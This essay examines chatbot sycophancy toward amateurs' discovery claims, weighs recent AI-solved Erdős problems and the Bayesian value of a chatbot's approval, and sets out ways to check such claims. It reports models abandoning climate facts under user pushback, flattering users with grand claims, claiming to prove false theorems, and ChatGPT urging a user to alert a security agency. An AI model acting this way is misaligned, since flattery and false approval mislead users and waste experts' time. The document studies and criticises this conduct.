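Disagreement that lasts for only one reply is of little use to someone who keeps arguing. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) covers a study by UNESCO and University College London, reported in November 2026, which found that users could get popular models to quickly abandon established facts about climate change by pushing back. Climate science is among the best-documented subjects in any model's training data. A new theory of numbers has no such literature behind the objections to it, so a model would probably give way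 on it at least as easily. (The headline's word "design" goes beyond the finding, since models that nobody meant to be sycophantic could also give way.)

Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports a Stanford study that also suggests progress has not been steady. Nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models rarely cite papers that don't exist. But three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

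### Choice or correction?

Kirgis and colleagues take the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 as evidence that these behaviours are "influenced by the policy choices of major AI companies". That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't mean OpenAI chose the earlier behaviour. Before OpenAI had a launch test for sycophancy, its staff could have made GPT-4o more flattering without knowing by how much.

GPT-4o made about twice as many grand claims as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 Turbo, which counts against the idea that language models flatter users by default until somebody fixes it. Something in the later training made matters worse. The user feedback that OpenAI was collecting is an obvious possible cause, but the scores aren't enough to confirm that.

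Testing for sycophancy hasn't been enough by itself either. Anthropic has done it since 2022, and Opus 4.7 still made grand claims in more than a fifth of its *DelusionEval* replies. Part of the reason may be technical. Myra Cheng, who led the Stanford work on disputes, told the Journal that a model "has no idea which parts of a prompt are wrong" and has to accept the user's framing. This is a good explanation for bad relationship advice, where only someone else knows the missing facts, but a weaker one for mathematics, where DeepSeek-V3.1 could find many of the errors when told to look.

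Incentives may explain why sycophancy has outlasted invented references. Fake citations annoy users, so fixing the problem pleases customers. Cheng and her colleagues say sycophancy creates "perverse incentives" because the feature that causes harm also attracts people. If they are right, companies will correct it more slowly than other faults unless outsiders keep measuring it.

By 2026 the gap between companies had become very wide. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 have version dates only days apart in March. On the same excerpts, GPT-5.4 made grand claims in 6.7 percent of its replies and Grok in 49.1 percent. GPT-5.4's lower rate makes it hard to argue that Grok's was unavoidable, though the scores don't show whether xAI, Grok's developer, had measured it before release.

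## When is a chatbot right to encourage a claim of discovery?

A chatbot is right to encourage a claim of discovery only as far as the evidence supports it. By late 2026, an amateur's AI-written proof could no longer be assumed wrong. AI systems had solved several open problems in mathematics, and a 23-year-old with no formal training had obtained one of the solutions with a single prompt.

Someone who calls a result a discovery is claiming that it is correct, new and important. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a chatbot may have good grounds for calling a result correct but none for calling it new or important. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but it takes some knowledge of the literature to recognize that Leonhard Euler noticed essentially this pattern in the eighteenth century.

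Encouraging someone to keep working also takes less evidence than encouraging them to believe they have succeeded. An idea with one chance in a thousand of being right may be worth an evening of testing, but it doesn't justify warning a national security agency, as ChatGPT urged Allan Brooks to do.

### Open problems that AI has solved

Many of the year's results answer questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. Models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, within a budget of $300 per problem.

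OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Larger budgets and repeated attempts raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. That is about one family for every eleven problems. The success rate may have been higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page for a benchmark of 68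 problems, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them through this release.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group had not endorsed them.

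Epoch AI's problems had advantages that most amateur theories lack. Mathematicians had stated them exactly and thought them worth solving, and a program could reject a bad proof. Even so, Astra failed on 66 of the 68 problems within the standard budget.

### Liam Price and problem 1196

Brooks's formulas did not persuade Terence Tao in 2025, but the next year he helped write a paper that grew out of another amateur's ChatGPT session. The amateur, Liam Price, has no formal training in mathematics and had not yet attended university, according to Nature (2026). In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price recalls giving the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle Monday afternoon without knowing what it was.

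The problem concerned primitive sets, meaning sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. The score of a set is the sum of 1/(a ln a) over its members a. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best upper limit on the score that anyone had proved was about 1.399.

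The proof in Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, relies on random chains of numbers in which each divides the next. One way to make such a chain is to start from a number n and divide it by q with probability

Λ(q)/ln n

where Λ(q) is ln p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12, the chain moves to 6 or to 3 with probability 0.28 each, and to 4 with probability 0.44. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain, so the chances of the chain passing through each member can't add up to more than 1. If the chain passes through each large number a with a probability of at least roughly 1/(a ln a), the score can't be much more than 1 either.

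The formula behind these probabilities was well known in related parts of mathematics, but nobody had applied it to this kind of problem. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and collectively took a slight wrong turn.

The model supplied this idea and a rough proof. Price chose the problem, ran the prompt and sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Jared Duker Lichtman, the Stanford mathematician who had proved the 1.399 limit, called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened the proof, and the company Math Inc. checked a version of it in Lean. Price and Barreto are among the paper's eight authors.

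Readers of *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a forum thread started by pr337h4m, shared the prompt. It asks for a "proof or disproof" and mentions that the argument may need to be creative. The model worked for 80 minutes. Price, the amateur, had no theory of his own for the model to agree with. He said afterwards that it "came up with what looked like a right solution", which was roughly as confident as his evidence justified. He then showed the solution to someone who knew more.

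Price's success is a good reason to encourage amateurs to try AI on well-defined problems. It is much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot should praise a theory that a user brought to it or developed with it. There appears to be no documented case of experts confirming a discovery of that kind by a non-specialist. Price also often gave Erdős problems to the AI, and the reports don't include how many attempts failed.

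### How much is a chatbot's approval worth?

As an illustration, suppose 100 out of a million amateur claims are right. A chatbot that approves 95 percent of right claims and 50 percent of wrong ones will approve 95 right claims and 499,950 wrong ones, so an approved claim has about a 0.02 percent chance of being right. If the developer cuts approval of wrong claims to 5 percent, the chatbot approves 95 right claims and 49,995 wrong ones, and the chance rises to about 0.19 percent.

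By Bayes' rule, approval from the improved chatbot multiplies the odds that a claim is right by 19 (95/5) instead of 1.9 (95/50), but the user is still almost certainly wrong. For an approved claim to have an even chance of being right, the chatbot would have to approve only about one in 10,500 wrong claims.

| Share of claims that are right | Chance that an approved claim is right, with 50% false approvals | With 5% | With 0.05% |
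|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.19% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.9% | 16% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 17% | 68% | 99.5% |

The share of claims that are true to begin with matters as much as the quality of the chatbot. Someone who gives a strong model a precisely stated problem probably has better odds than someone whose theory redefines time, so the same approval should leave them more likely to be right. But chatbots are far from a false approval rate of 0.05 percent in mathematics. GPT-5.5, the best of the models tested on false theorems, claimed to prove more than a quarter of them.

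A chatbot that dismissed every amateur claim without reading it would be right 99.99 percent of the time in this example but would miss all 100 discoveries, so a high rate of correct verdicts is a poor goal. A chatbot would be more useful if it told the user how rarely such claims succeed and suggested the easiest test that could show this one to be wrong.

### Checking a claim

The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax collected several such tests in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide on the forum LessWrong. Eggsyntax warns that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, and asks readers to check their work however confident they are.

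One test is to show the work to a leading model that has never discussed it, preferably as a stranger's work, so that the model is less likely to flatter the user. eggsyntax wants users to decide beforehand how they will react to the verdict. A reader objected that users should engage with the model's arguments instead. eggsyntax answered that people who have been fooled already had plenty of feedback on the details, and can easily dismiss a verdict they don't like. This seems right for someone like Brooks, who had spent weeks discussing details with ChatGPT. The reader's advice would suit someone who can tell whether a criticism is sound.

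A chatbot can still get the answer wrong in a new session. *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes a paper produced with GPT that Gemini 3.0 called a breakthrough. Gemini immediately reversed its assessment when shown earlier work. eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini because it could become sycophantic even with the guide's prompt, though an earlier Gemini model had helped Brooks give up his belief.

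The guide also calls for a specific, quantitative prediction, recorded publicly before an experiment that could prove it false. Several readers thought this too narrow because scientists also make observations, build equipment and explain known results. One reader gave Darwin as an example. eggsyntax agreed with much of this but feared that people who had been fooled would think any exception applied to them.

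A successful prediction can mislead too. Someone who had tested n² + n + 41 only up to n = 9 could correctly predict that the next 30 values are prime, but the claim that the formula always gives primes would still be false. In physics, a correct prediction is weak support for a new theory if the accepted theory predicts the same thing. Some theories fail before any experiment because they combine incompatible quantities. A chatbot could easily catch eggsyntax's example of this, which adds the number of seconds since the Big Bang to a "level of meaningness".

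Rerunning code outside the chat would expose a success that the chatbot had made up, but not a program that runs properly and tests the wrong thing. For instance, a program that creates an encryption key and then finds it in its own memory will appear to succeed on any computer.

A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, but only for the exact statement in the file. Epoch AI points out that the guarantee depends on translating the problem correctly. If the file restricts n to numbers below 40, Lean will accept a correct proof about n² + n + 41 that doesn't establish the user's claim. If the assumptions contradict each other, such as n > 5 and n < 3, Lean will accept a proof of anything about n. Bloom compared the machine-written statements in the benchmark with the original problems, but an amateur whose chatbot wrote both the theory and its definitions may have nobody to make that comparison.

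Translating a proof into Lean can also take an enormous amount of work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points in the plane, in 18 pages. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to build up a deep result that the paper could cite.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether somebody has already published the result. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. In the report reposted by SoylentNews, Bloom calls this "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site listed the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published ones. Weil made this mistake even though he had expert colleagues.

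A user can search the literature with a chatbot too, but the wording of the request matters. One of the guide's readers advised asking whether prior work exists, because models readily say yes when asked whether an idea is new. A search that finds nothing may only mean that earlier researchers used different words. Any sources the chatbot finds also need checking. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) cites a study in which specialist legal research tools returned false information or misreported a real source 17 to 33 percent of the time. The rate for mathematics may differ.

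That leaves review by an expert. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on its attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Experts can also judge whether a result matters. One reader of the LessWrong guide, who reviews conference papers, often receives results that are correct but uninteresting. But experts make mistakes, and many never reply, which a user shouldn't take as a verdict either way.

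### The load on experts

Nobody seems to have counted the false discovery claims that reach mathematicians, physicists, journals or preprint servers, but there are figures on related things, such as disclosed AI use. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 percent of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial research contribution. Many of these papers may be good, and some of the increase may come from researchers becoming more open about using AI.

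Fabricated references are a more direct sign of careless work. An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, reported by Retraction Watch, found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. These figures, too, mostly reflect what professionals publish. They show that editors have more to check, but not how much of the extra work comes from amateurs.

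OpenAI's October release gives some idea of what it is like to read a sudden flood of claims. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. These manuscripts came from a leading company with an advisory group, so mathematicians had far more reason to read them than to read an email from a stranger.

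A chatbot's false approvals could add to this load. With the illustrative numbers above, if every user with an approved claim wrote to an expert, experts would read about 5,300 claims for each correct one at a false approval rate of 50 percent, and about 530 at 5 percent. At 20 minutes per claim, that is nearly a year of full-time work at the higher rate and about a month at the lower. A more sceptical chatbot would save experts a lot of time, even though most of the claims it approved would still be wrong.

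Experts don't have time to read everything carefully, so they filter by appearance and can miss a real result. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae. Price's proof was also badly written, but it contained an idea that specialists had missed. A chatbot, meanwhile, can put an empty theory into fluent, professional prose. Writing quality has become a poor guide to whether a result is real, so an amateur with a serious claim now needs a Lean proof, or a collaborator who can vouch for it, more than before.

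### The case for encouraging amateurs

Discouragement can also do harm. One person who replied to the LessWrong guide had been deep in a similar project when they first read it, and felt "crushed and humiliated". They carried on, half-convinced that the warning didn't apply to them, and wrote to experts who never answered. They then decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it. This person saw a real risk of "people with sensible ideas being discouraged". Their experience also suggests that brushing people off may not save experts any work, since someone who can't get a short informal answer may submit a paper for peer review instead.

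Amateurs can contribute by trying things that specialists don't bother with. Price and Barreto helped start the wave of AI attempts on Erdős problems in late 2025 by giving randomly chosen problems to a free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher encouraged them by paying for better subscriptions, without claiming that they had already discovered anything. A chatbot can do something similar by helping a user turn a vague idea into a question that can be answered, or by suggesting a small, related unsolved problem.

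Most people who explore mathematics or physics with a chatbot will never find anything new, but their time can still be well spent. Brooks began with a good question about pi and got a good answer. A chatbot harms learning when it hides a mistake that users could have learned from, or persuades them that they are too advanced to need textbooks and teachers.

A chatbot could tell the user with the prime formula that his pattern is remarkable and holds for the first 40 values, that it fails at n = 40, and that Euler was struck by it too. It could then offer to explain why 41 works so much better than most numbers, which involves deep number theory and the number 163. The user could check the failure with a calculator and look up the rest.
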